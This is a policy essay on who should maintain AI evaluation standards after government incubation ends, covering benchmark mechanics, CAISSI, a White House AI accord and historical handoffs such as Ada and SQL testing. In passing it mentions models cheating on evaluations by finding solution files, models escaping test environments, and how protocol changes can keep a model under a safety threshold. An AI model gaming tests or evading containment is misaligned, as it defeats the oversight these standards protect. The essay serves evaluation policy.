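# Who Should Steward AI Evaluation Standards After Government Incubation Ends

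## What AI evaluation standards are and who keeps them now

An AI evaluation standard is an agreed way of testing AI systems. It sets out the questions, how to ask them, how to score the answers and any mark that a system has to reach. Developers use such tests to compare models, and governments use them to judge whether a model could help someone, for example, break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. In the last few years, small government offices have done much of the work on tests for dangerous abilities. They include the UK's AI Security Institute and a centre in the US Commerce Department now called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

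Incubation is the period in which a government body develops, funds and runs a standard. The government may later want to pass the work on, or may simply lose interest in it, and then somebody else has to keep the tests in working order. A handoff is the transfer of this responsibility. The steward is the body that maintains the standard, decides on changes and protects its secret parts. No AI evaluation standard appears to have been completely handed off so far, so most of the evidence on how to do it comes by analogy from other fields.

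### The parts of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. For example, a benchmark to test whether an AI model can find security flaws in software could use 100 short programs, each with one planted flaw. An answer would count as correct if the model named the faulty line and supplied an input that makes the program crash, and the score would be the number of flaws found.

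A benchmark also needs an evaluation protocol, the written procedure for running the test and reporting the result. The protocol specifies how long the model gets for each program, whether it may run the code and how many attempts it has. Test software then gives the programs to the model, records what the model does and scores the answers. The British institute's Inspect is a well-known example. The last component is the pass mark. Suppose a government wants extra safeguards on any model that finds 50 flaws or more. Reaching the mark would trigger those safeguards, so a developer in a hurry to release a model would rather score low than high.

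Small choices in the protocol can decide which side of the mark a model lands on. Say a model finds any given flaw on 30% of its attempts. With one attempt per program it scores about 30. With three attempts, and credit for any success, the chance of finding each flaw is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, and the same model on the same programs scores 66 and sets off the alarm. (The sum assumes that the attempts are independent and the flaws equally hard. Real flaws vary, so the real gain would be smaller.)

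Scores also vary by chance. If a model finds half of all such flaws in the long run, its score on a sample of 100 programs has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points, so anything from 40 to 60 would be unremarkable. A steward who wants to tell a 46 from a 54 needs more programs, and halving the standard error takes 400.

A benchmark can also be contaminated, meaning that test questions or answers appear in a model's training data. If 20 of the programs and their solutions were in that data, the model above might recall all 20 and find 30% of the remaining 80. Its score would rise from 30 to 44 with no change in its ability to find flaws. Stewards guard against this with a hidden test set, which they keep from developers and the public. A hidden set doesn't address saturation, which occurs when every new model finds 97 or more of the flaws. The benchmark then no longer distinguishes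 between models, and the steward needs harder programs.

### A steward's ordinary year

The steward spends most of the year correcting errors in the test. For example, a developer might report that program 37 has two flaws but the scoring rule accepts only the planted one. The steward checks the complaint, corrects the answer key and decides whether to rescore every model already tested. If it doesn't rescore them, old and new scores can't be compared, so the corrected test needs a new version number and a note on what changed.

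A month later, a company changes how outside programs connect to its models, and the test software stops working. Somebody has to fix it before the next release. Then a new kind of model arrives that can work on one problem for hours, and tests with a limit of 30 minutes per program start to underestimate what it can do. A longer limit makes the results more accurate, but each run costs more.

High scores need a second look as well, because a model can reach the right answer by the wrong route, for instance by finding the file that holds the solutions. This is a live problem for real stewards: the research blog on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official web page, carries a post on cheating in evaluations of AI agents. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the Commerce Department agency that houses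 the centre.)

The steward needs to keep a list of who may see the hidden programs, record who has seen them, and replace any that leak. About once a year, it should also review whether the alarm should still be set at 50. This work requires staff who could earn much more at the companies whose models they test.

Most of these jobs look clerical, but nearly every one of them moves somebody's score.

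### Legitimacy, responsiveness and capture

Since the steward's decisions have winners and losers, it matters who makes them and how. Three yardsticks help in comparing candidates for the job.

Legitimacy is the acceptance of a steward's right to decide by those its decisions affect, together with their grounds for accepting it. Political scientists distinguish three kinds. With input legitimacy, people accept a decision because they, or someone like them, took part in it. With throughput legitimacy, they accept it because the steward followed known rules, heard objections and gave reasons. With output legitimacy, they care mainly about results, and trust a test because the models it flags as dangerous turn out to be so. A steward can have one kind without the others. For example, a committee that represents every interest can still produce a useless test, and outsiders may distrust a good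 test that three experts wrote in private. A practical sign of legitimacy is that a developer whose model does badly disputes the result through the steward's own procedure and keeps using the test.

Responsiveness is how quickly and how well a steward changes a standard when technology or risks change. It is the easiest of the yardsticks to measure, because evaluators can count the days between the report of a leaked question and a corrected version of the test, or the months a saturated benchmark stays in use. But consultation takes time, so a steward that changes a test overnight probably hasn't consulted anyone.

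Capture occurs when a steward's decisions shift towards the interests of those it tests or those who pay it. It usually shows in a pattern of decisions rather than a single one, because almost any change to a test has a respectable technical reason. For example, over three years a steward might drop questions mostly after a large funder's model has done badly on them, or every revision of the protocol might make the test less likely to trigger a warning. An outsider can see such a pattern only if the steward publishes its changes with dates and reasons, so secrecy makes capture harder to detect or rule out. Governments can capture a steward too. A ministry that pays for a test may want a national champion to do well on it, or may want an awkward finding delayed until after an election.

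### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The American centre has had three names. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The current name, which news agencies were writing as CAISSI by mid-October 2026, reflects Donald Trump's order of 29 September that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

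According to NIST, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, assesses foreign systems, and helps industry develop voluntary standards. Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, pointed out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. The centre seems to have tested two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, only days before the Commerce Department blocked them, and its findings apparently had little influence on the decision, even though the centre is part of that department.

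The American centre is also small. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and Transformer put its 2026 funding at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The British institute has far more, roughly $80 million to $90 million, working back from published comparisons. It also seems to get more done with its money. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for their mid-2026 models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This is a crude measure, because a centre under orders not to publish may also find things that never reach a company's document, but outsiders have few others.

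Leadership has changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the White House removed the new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The next head, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

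Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre in June to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented a new executive order. Testing inside the government would continue. The 2 June order called for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

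The pause has had at least one exception. NIST's news items include an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, about a week after the reported order. The item still uses the name CAISI, so it probably dates from before the autumn. But in November the Associated Press was still describing the centre as having stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. The pause probably remains in force for American models, while reports on Chinese ones can still appear. That would fit the centre's mandate, which includes evaluating the systems of "adversaries", and it would spare American companies embarrassment. This is an inference from one item, but if it is right, publication depends on whose model is being evaluated, which is close to the pattern described above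 as a sign of capture.

Who directs the staff is a partly separate question. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In the spring, the commerce secretary had already invited both men to co-manage the centre. According to the Journal's sources, Cairncross was also one of the officials who ordered the halt to publication. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, added that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

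People disagree about how bad this is. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise technical findings or soften them in deference to the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, and a White House official told The Information that the change was made because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The argument about prominence deserves some weight, since people paid the centre little attention in its old position. But a move that gives an office more influence can also make it less independent, and a steward of evaluation standards needs independence more, because ministers can get advice elsewhere and a test result is useful only if it would have been the same under a different minister.

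The framework that the June order called for has not helped the centre's legitimacy either. The White House finalised it in August but had not released it by 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on the delay. A day earlier, in a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns on AI policy, a group of advocacy organisations had asked the president to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the text, outsiders cannot know which tests the government runs, what protocol it follows or what pass mark it sets.

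### The White House Accord and its deadlines

As the public centre became less active, the administration began a separate effort. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which early reports listed as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company). Mascellino described four layers of control that each company should set up. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

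The accord had no dates at first. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quoted the White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for internal controls that keep its models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways.
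- By 31 January 2027 each company is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls in place. It "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same day to review its compliance.

The year-end deadline also covers roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

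The companies will write the minimum standards themselves, as The News International reported and the word "internal" in the White House statement suggests. Under the accord, the signatories also meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. No report gives a public body the job of drafting or approving the text. CAISSI could in principle take part, since helping industry with voluntary standards is one of its duties, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) names Kratsios and the task force's leaders in its account of the December meeting, and nobody from the centre. One report, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), states that contact between the companies and the task force would now run through the Frontier Model Forum, which would make this existing industry group the closest thing the accord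 has to a secretariat.

Standards for internal controls cover what a company does, such as cutting a model off from the internet while engineers test it, whereas evaluation standards cover how to find out whether those controls work. In practice, auditing a control soon requires an evaluation standard. An auditor judging whether a model stays inside its test environment must decide how many times to test it, with what tools, and how many escapes count as failure. These decisions amount to a protocol, a benchmark and a pass mark. If the January standards settle them, six companies will have written evaluation standards for their own models, possibly six different ones. If not, each auditor will have to make these decisions alone.

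The accord's largest gap concerns auditors. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, complained that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) said in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. Schellman sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but her complaint is correct on the accord's published terms. The accord also sets a date for hiring an auditor but none for finishing an audit, as Stan noted.

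Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the accord, so a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Trump himself called the commitments "morally binding." He argued for self-policing on the grounds that the models are very complex and hard for an outsider to get into. He has a point, since the companies know their systems better than anyone. Four months from signature to minimum standards is also fast, so the accord does well on responsiveness if the companies keep to the dates. It does badly on the other two yardsticks, because only the companies under test take part in writing the standards, and each chooses and pays its own auditor. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start, and its text leaves open the possibility that Congress or regulators may later turn the commitments into law.

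### No announced exit

No government appears to have announced an end to incubation. A planned exit would normally include a date, a named successor, and a list of the tests, software and secret questions to be transferred. There is no public sign of any of these for CAISI, and its official list of duties has no end date. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that the House science committee took up in late June, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The larger proposals in Congress would give it more money or move it elsewhere. Transformer wrote in July that CAISI "isn't under threat" but "has been sidelined".

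The American centre has the problems of a neglected steward, and a handoff would fix only some of them. It has little money, though the reports describe no cut in 2026, and a private steward would have to find the same money elsewhere. It is no longer open, at least about American models, and a new steward could publish just as little unless its founding terms required it to publish. The centre has also lost independence. A handoff seems the natural remedy for that, but it would help only if the new steward were more independent of the companies than the centre is of the White House.

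Neglect can also transfer stewardship without anyone deciding to. If the six companies have minimum standards in place by the end of January and the public centre has still published nothing, auditors will use the companies' standards because they will have little else to use. Insurers and customers may then start to ask for those standards too. A government that later wanted to choose a steward carefully would first have to displace standards already in use.

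## Deciding what to hand over, and when

A government that wants to choose its successor, rather than find one already in place, should start by listing what it has to hand over. An evaluation standard has at least seven parts: the text of the protocol, the public questions, the hidden questions, the test software, the reference results (scores of known models, kept for comparison), the name, and the power to set the pass mark. These parts can go to different bodies at different times.

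Who should maintain each part depends partly on how fast it goes out of date. A part that is outdated within weeks needs full-time staff, while a slower body can look after one that lasts for years. Few bodies can hold a part that would be dangerous to disclose. Usually someone stands to gain from changing a part, and they should not be in charge of it.

### An inventory for one cyber test

In the invented test from the previous section, a model looks for flaws in 100 short programs, and a score of 50 triggers extra safeguards. Suppose the office that runs the test has published 30 of the programs as examples and keeps 70 hidden, including ten from software in daily use with real flaws that the makers have not fixed yet.

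| Part | How fast it ages | Harm from disclosure | Who gains by changing it | Sensible course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol text | About a year, faster when models learn new ways of working | None | Developers who want a low score, through fewer attempts or less time | Hand over, but let the holder of the pass mark veto changes that move scores |
| 30 public programs | Already stale as a measure, still useful for practice | None | Almost nobody | Hand over first |
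| 60 hidden programs with planted flaws | At once if they leak, otherwise when models find nearly all the flaws | Ruins the test but gives attackers nothing | Any developer who has seen them | Hand over late, to a body with vetted staff |
| 10 hidden programs with real flaws | When the makers fix the flaws | Serious, since attackers could use them the same day | Developers near the pass mark | Keep in government until the makers fix them, then publish |
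| Test software | Weeks, since any company can break it by changing how programs connect to its models | None, if the answer key is elsewhere | Developers whose models suit the default settings | Hand over early |
| Reference results | Slowly for open-weight models; nobody can rerun a closed model once its maker retires it | Little | Developers with embarrassing old scores | Give the steward a copy and put another in a public archive |
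| Name | Hardly at all | None | Anyone who sells certificates | Keep and license |
| Power to set the pass mark | Needs a yearly review | Developers can aim just below a published mark | Developers near the mark, and ministers with a favourite company | Keep, or give to a body that developers do not pay |

Using two rows for hidden questions instead of one reduces the number of programs that have to stay inside the government from 70 to ten, and those ten can leave once someone repairs them.

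But dividing the parts between bodies has a drawback, because some of them do the same job. Whoever controls the protocol can change when the alarm goes off without changing the pass mark. The model in the earlier example finds a given flaw on 30% of its attempts, so it scores about 66 with three attempts per program, 51 with two (1 − 0.7² = 0.51), and 30 with one. With the pass mark still at 50, a steward could stop the alarm from going off by cutting the attempts from three to one.

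This is where the reference results earn their keep. Before any change to the protocol, the steward can run several open-weight models under both the old rules and the new ones, and the holder of the pass mark can then move the mark so that the same models set it off. A model that scores exactly 50 with three attempts finds each flaw about 21% of the time and would score 37 with two, so the mark should drop to 37. (As before, this assumes independent attempts and equally hard flaws. Real reference runs would replace the assumption with measurements.)

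Buyers will trust a test with a familiar name without checking who now writes the questions. A government in a hurry might give the name away along with everything else because it seems trivial. If the government instead keeps the name and licenses it, it can at least stop a later steward from using it for an easier test.

### Inspect and Inspect Evals

Test software has already moved a long way out of government. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made Inspect open source in May 2024, so anyone may copy, use and change it. An Inspect test consists of a dataset of questions and target answers, solvers that put the questions to the model, and a scorer. The software logs each run. In the opening example of the documentation, AISI's *Inspect*, an AI model scores the answers because they are likely to be too involved for a simple text match. The choice of grader therefore belongs on the inventory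 too. If the steward has one model grade every answer and the company behind it retires that model, the steward has to pick another, and scores may shift even though the models under test have not changed.

AISI still appears to be Inspect's steward, since the documentation lists it as the author and the code sits in a UK government repository. But a good deal of the work seems to come from outside AISI. Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, was on AISI's technical staff in 2024, but an AISI announcement now lists him as founder at Meridian Labs. More than 240 people have contributed to the main code, and the evaluation group METR, which has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect, is an active contributor. Neither the announcement nor the front page of the documentation identifies who has the final say on changes, so a user who disagreed with one could not tell from either page whom to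 appeal to.

Because Inspect's code is open, nobody can lose it or withhold it from others. If AISI closed, METR could continue from a copy immediately. A rival group could do the same with different default settings, and "tested with Inspect" would then no longer mean one thing. The assets AISI could hand over are the right to approve changes, the Inspect name, and the package that users install. These matter more as alternatives disappear. Apollo Research, another evaluator, dropped its in-house framework after a three-month trial of Inspect and now builds all its new evaluations on it.

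The public questions are even further from AISI's control. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire presented a collection of ready-made tests that AISI had built with two outside organisations, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, and invited anyone to add to it. The collection has grown from dozens of tests to more than 200. Many are versions of benchmarks that other people wrote, such as the cyber benchmark Cybench, so AISI can hand over its versions but has no say over the originals. Upkeep is more likely to be a problem, since a volunteer who contributed a test in 2024 may not want to repair it in 2027.

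Running a serious test also takes more than software and questions. The AISI announcement introduced an Engineering Playbook, a guide to what evaluators need besides Inspect: a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to audit calls to model providers, and the computing power to host large models. AISI observed that each team doing serious evaluations tends to build this from scratch and rarely documents it. Any government planning a handoff would need to write such a guide, and AISI has written one, though it has not announced a handoff.

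### The classified cyber benchmark

At the other extreme, one test may never leave government. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. The process must also include a threshold, determined by the NSA director, at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", the kind that developers may show the government before release. The three agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, while they develop the process, but Commerce is not among those the director must consult about the threshold.

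In the inventory's terms, the NSA holds the pass mark and the agencies jointly hold the hidden questions. The order provides for the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not give anyone a right to see them. It also rules out using this part of the order to create compulsory licensing, so developers do not need permission to release a model over the threshold.

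The secrecy is probably justified. Realistic questions about breaking into networks could reveal which flaws the NSA knows about and how its own staff would exploit them. Private contractors with security clearances could still write and run the questions, even if the government keeps authority over the test. Handing that authority to a multistakeholder body would be much harder, because most of its members could not see the test.

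The agencies could hand over an unclassified companion to the classified test that uses planted flaws. They would run both tests on the same models and publish only how often the two tests agreed. If the companion flagged nine of the ten models that the classified test flagged, outsiders would have a usable stand-in and a rough idea of its error. The agencies might refuse because publishing the figure would reveal a little about the classified threshold. But without a companion, outsiders have to take the classified result on trust, and a different president could rewrite the whole arrangement with another order.

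### Ada: a transfer with a named recipient

Timing is hard to settle by reasoning alone, so it helps to look at programmes that the US government planned to leave. The closest thing to a full transfer of a test suite involved Ada, a programming language created for the Defense Department. A compiler translates code into machine instructions, and compilers that handle the same code differently produce different programs. The department therefore required compilers to be "validated" by passing a common test suite, in use since 1983. Independent laboratories ran the tests, and a single office settled disputes. In reply to an estimate of about $20,000 per test, Brashear (1996) pointed out in a newsgroup post that some laboratories would do a simple one for $12,000 or less.

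In April 1997, the US Defense Department dropped its rule that its programmers must use Ada. It then put nothing in the 1998 budget for the Ada Joint Program Office, which cost about $4 million a year. Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (1998) reported that the Ada Resource Association, a consortium of companies selling Ada compilers and tools, would take over the validation programme. John Hamilton, a former head of the office, objected that awkward disputes come up in validation and that vendors are "ill-equipped to deal with" them. Officials answered that Ada was a commercial success and had a healthy community of its own.

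The association accepted the work on 30 September 1998, according to SIGAda's *GNAT Ada 95 compilers*, but the government remained involved. Taft (1999), who worked for one of the association's seven member compiler vendors, told a newsgroup that by January 1999 the association was sponsoring a new testing authority together with a standards centre in the Defense Department.

A year later, ISO/IEC's international standard *Information technology — Programming languages — Ada* (1999) set rules that largely wrote down what the department had been doing for 15 years. As terms for a handoff, they are hard to improve on. The new authority had to start with the old test suite, and every laboratory had to use the same one. Anyone could have a copy for the cost of reproduction. Major additions needed at least six months of public review, and the authority kept public lists of tests it had withdrawn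 or changed.

Randy Brukardt, who ran the new authority, explained in a 2005 newsgroup post that certificate fees paid most of the costs and the association covered any shortfall. Brukardt conceded a potential conflict of interest but thought it harmless in practice, since rival vendors would rarely agree on how to bend a test and anyone could appeal a technical ruling to the experts who maintain the language standard. As head of the authority, Brukardt had a reason to defend it, but acknowledged that cheating would not be hard because vendors handled the results before the testers saw them. The government's scheme had weaknesses too, and Brukardt knew of or suspected several falsified results from that period.

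Formal testing then faded away. Brukardt, answering a question from Duchêne (2010) in *Strange story with Ada validation*, wrote that nobody was formally testing compilers any more. Vendors still ran the shared suite themselves and saw little reason to also pay for a certificate. The standard for formal testing remains in place, and ISO/IEC confirmed it again in March 2026.

This was a decent outcome for compilers, because vendors want their compilers to work and customers notice when they don't. But a test of dangerous abilities would fail completely if it ended with developers grading their own models on public questions. Under the Ada rules, a laboratory also sent the report of a failed test only to the client. That rule would need to be reversed for AI, because a government most needs to hear about the models that show dangerous abilities.

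### SQL: an exit with an open invitation

NIST gave up its SQL tests in the same period, much less formally. SQL is the language that programs use to query databases, and NIST had required relational databases bought by federal agencies to conform to the SQL standard. Vendors paid NIST to test their products, usually because a federal tender required it. Route Fifty's *NIST draws fire to plans to halt testing* (1996) reported that NIST meant to pass the testing to industry and standards groups by early 1997. Mark Skall, who headed the testing division, said that NIST would not "just walk away", and officials promised to continue until they had found another organisation to run the programme.

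Wills, Saranga and colleagues (1997) asked NIST to go on developing the SQL tests in *The Role of NIST in SQL Standardization*. They wrote for IBM, Informix, Oracle and Sybase, which by their own count had over 85% of a $20 billion market. They argued that wherever the work went, vendors and customers were unlikely to see the new tester as free of unfair influence or committed for the long term.

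In April, NIST's *Notice of Termination of Validation Services for Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (1997) announced that SQL validation would end 84 days later, on 1 July. NIST wanted to develop tests for emerging technologies rather than run a testing service for established ones. It named no successor, but gave advance notice so that "interested parties may establish testing services if they wish". Agencies that still wanted validation could specify their own, and the test suites were free online. In October, NIST (1997) announced the end of validation for several other standards, including COBOL, Fortran and C, and offered its materials to anyone who wanted to set up a programme.

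So the tests were available, and at least one company tried to offer the service. Criley (2001) wrote in a newsgroup post that EDS would certify products for SQL, C, COBOL and Fortran as well as Ada, but that a colleague there regularly complained that nobody outside the Ada community had taken this up. This evidence is second-hand, but it agrees with Gorman (2001), who found no working market for SQL testing in *Is SQL a Real Standard Anymore?* Gorman had been secretary of the US committee for the SQL standard since 1978 and had campaigned against NIST's withdrawal. He dates the end of NIST's testing to 1996, earlier than the official notice does, perhaps because NIST stopped developing new tests before it stopped running the old ones.

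Gorman argues that federal agencies could not buy an untested database, so passing the test gave vendors a chance at sales. Once that pressure was gone, they had no reason to pay for testing. In a 2001 survey, he found that most vendors were adding features from the newest SQL standard, but the vast majority did not intend to follow the standard when adding them. Their products might have diverged anyway, and Gorman admitted that another of his predictions, higher prices, could not be checked because nobody had kept the records.

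Gorman cites a NIST-commissioned study estimating that a testing programme costing about $600,000 saved about $35 million. Four companies with most of a $20 billion market could have covered that cost. They had a respectable reason not to, since customers would distrust a test the vendors paid for, but it also saved them money. Much of the saving from testing presumably went to buyers, who were too scattered to organise a replacement.

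The Ada vendors were smaller and did pay. Their customers probably explain much of the difference. The Ada Information Clearinghouse's *Compilers and Conformity* mentions aircraft controls, air traffic control and rail systems, where differences between compilers could make safety checks much harder. In Criley's 2001 discussion, four years after the Defense Department dropped its mandate, another participant said an Ada compiler was quite difficult to sell without validation on at least some platforms.

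### The smart grid panel

The Smart Grid Interoperability Panel had the longest preparation. NIST set it up in late 2009 to coordinate standards for electricity networks in which meters, substations and other equipment exchange data. NIST paid an outside administrator about $5 million to $7 million a year to run it, with much of the money coming from the 2009 economic stimulus, according to NettedAutomation's *SGIP will migrate to SGIP 2.0 in January 2013* (2012). The stimulus money was temporary, and NIST had planned from the beginning for the panel to become independent. In July 2012 the panel's board backed a plan to make it a self-sustaining non-profit, according to NIST's *SGIP Governing Board Votes to Support New Business Sustainment Plan* (2012).

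The new body began operating independently in January 2013. By March it had 145 member organisations, according to NIST's newsletter that month, and by May 2014 it had 193. NIST stayed closely involved. *SGIP Update* (Boynton and Prochaska, 2014) listed three NIST votes on the panel's technical committee and a NIST chair for its committee on testing and certification.

However, the panel was never funded entirely by its members. NIST signed an agreement in April 2013 to keep contributing money, and in November 2015 the panel won another $2.1 million from NIST in a competitive bid (*Smart Grid Interoperability Panel (SGIP) wins NIST funding opportunity*, SecurityInfoWatch, 2015). NIST's outside advisers had declared the move a success in their report on 2012, before the new body was fully operational. In 2017 the panel merged into a larger non-profit, the Smart Electric Power Alliance. NIST's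 *Smart Grid Interoperability Panel* page describes the alliance as continuing to promote the panel's catalogue of standards, with NIST's support.

The work therefore survived, but the organisation built to do it lasted about four years as an independent body. A government that signs over a name or a set of hidden questions should consider what would happen to them in a merger. The analogy is also looser than the other two, because the panel coordinated standards that other bodies wrote and gave guidance to test programmes, and never had its own test suite to maintain.

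### Conditions for readiness

With these cases in mind, a government could ask for five things before it lets go of any part that matters:

- Somebody outside the office needs the results and will go on needing them, because a law, a large buyer or an insurer asks for them by name.
- There is money for writing new tests as well as running old ones, and it is committed for several years.
- A named recipient has run the current test alongside the government and got matching scores.
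- The public can read the rules for changing tests and settling disputes.
- The government has decided what it will go on doing itself, and has kept the staff to do it.

The case for lasting demand is the strongest. SQL testing seems to have collapsed when federal buyers stopped insisting on it, and Ada testing lasted while customers still asked for certificates. AI testing has little such demand now. The June order's framework is voluntary, and the White House accord commits six companies to hire auditors but doesn't specify which tests the auditors should use.

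The condition on money also has some support. The SQL vendors paid for test runs but looked to NIST to write new tests, and the smart grid panel still took federal money after it became independent. The condition matters more for AI because a cyber benchmark might be saturated within one or two generations of models, while the Ada suite could serve for years between revisions of the language. A steward that could afford to run existing tests but not to write new ones would soon be running a useless test.

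The evidence for published rules comes only from Ada. The evidence for a continuing government role is that the Defense Department and NIST stayed involved in the two transfers that went better, but they may have stayed because those programmes were already healthy.

None of the three cases documents a parallel run, so the argument for one rests on the arithmetic of AI tests. If the government and the new steward each drew their own 100 programs, each score would have a standard error of about 5 points. The difference between the two scores would have a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, so a 14-point gap for the same model could be due to chance. Both should therefore run the same programs several times on several models. Any consistent gap would then point to a difference in how the two bodies run the test, and they should find that difference before the handoff.

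Three cases can't support much more than this conclusion. All of them are American, and Ada and SQL differed in the size of the vendors, the kind of customer and whether the government named a successor, so nobody can tell how much each difference mattered. More seriously, compiler vendors want to pass their tests, and the questions were public, whereas a developer may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, and the questions have to stay secret. The old cases are therefore least useful as a guide to the parts that are hardest to hand over.

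The government should hand over the parts in stages, starting with the software and public questions and leaving the hidden questions and the pass mark until last, if it hands them over at all. The timing should depend on meeting set conditions, as it did when the US government gave up its oversight of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. Relying on a funding deadline instead is risky, since the CVE programme, the public list of software flaws, nearly lapsed in 2025 when its federal contract ran out.

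If the handover depends on conditions but has no date, an office that wants to keep its work can always find a condition that is not yet met. A review date would address this, provided the government must keep paying until the conditions are met. NIST officials made roughly that promise about SQL in September 1996. Seven months later, NIST announced the closing date with no successor in place, so the next such promise should be in a statute or a contract.

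## Choosing the kind of body

A statute or contract that provides for a handoff has to name a recipient, and Americans have proposed many. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. Its companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), explains that some of these would create a market of licensed private testers, and some would create a single testing body that is independent or nearly independent. Others would have a government office approve models before release, or place outsiders inside AI companies.

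Most of these plans, though, are about testers, which run a test on a model, rather than stewards, which maintain the test for everyone who runs it. One body can do both, but if a plan creates 20 testers and no steward, each tester has to write its own questions.

### Keeping the tests in government

The default is to keep the tests in government. A legislature can create a testing agency by statute, or a minister can set up an office inside a department, which is how the American and British institutes began. The head of the office answers to the minister, who answers to the legislature.

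The best argument for making government-run assessment permanent is that there are so few companies to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) put the number of frontier labs, the companies that train the most advanced models, at roughly five. The Institute thought that at that scale, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry started from scratch. This seems right, since a private tester with five possible customers would risk losing much of its business if it annoyed one of them. A government agency can also hold classified test questions, and legislators and courts already have ways to call it to account.

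The Institute was commenting on a framework under which CAISSI (still called CAISI in the bills and plans of mid-2026) would have to test models before release, but developers could release them anyway if the centre missed a deadline. Under such a rule, a staff shortage would let models through just as a lenient pass mark would. *Check Before Launch*, by the Washington think tank Third Way, judged the centre's $15 million budget too small for systematic assessment and added that private testing would also need a properly funded centre.

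Ministers can also interfere, as the White House's dealings with CAISSI suggest. A statute can make this harder by dividing the power to appoint members. CIO Dive reported that California Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, by early September 2026. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a seven-member commission that would write standards for auditors. The governor would appoint five members, from large and small AI businesses, academia, civil society and labour, for four-year terms. The attorney general and the head of the state accountancy board would hold the other two seats. When the campaign group Encode objected that one branch of government had too much influence, the bill's author agreed to let the Assembly speaker and the Senate rules committee appoint one member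 each.

The California Chamber of Commerce raised a different objection, that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. This is a fair objection to a commission that covers all of AI, but it applies less to a steward with a single cyber test. The state has until July 2027 to set up the commission, so there is no record to judge yet.

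### A laboratory or a foundation beside the agency

Federal pay limits make it hard for a government agency to hire AI researchers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the pay cap that applies to most federal workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. As a remedy, the Federation proposes a federally funded research and development centre, which the government funds and a university, non-profit or company runs under contract. Caltech runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory this way.

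CAISSI would oversee the National AI Laboratory, which would develop evaluation methods and benchmarks, test new models regularly and look for security risks. To create the laboratory, the Commerce Department would have to show that no existing organisation meets the need and that its own staff know enough to judge the work. It would then announce its intention, choose an operator and ask Congress for money. The department's only centre of this kind, for cybersecurity, took 17 months from the first notice in April 2013 to a contract with the non-profit MITRE.

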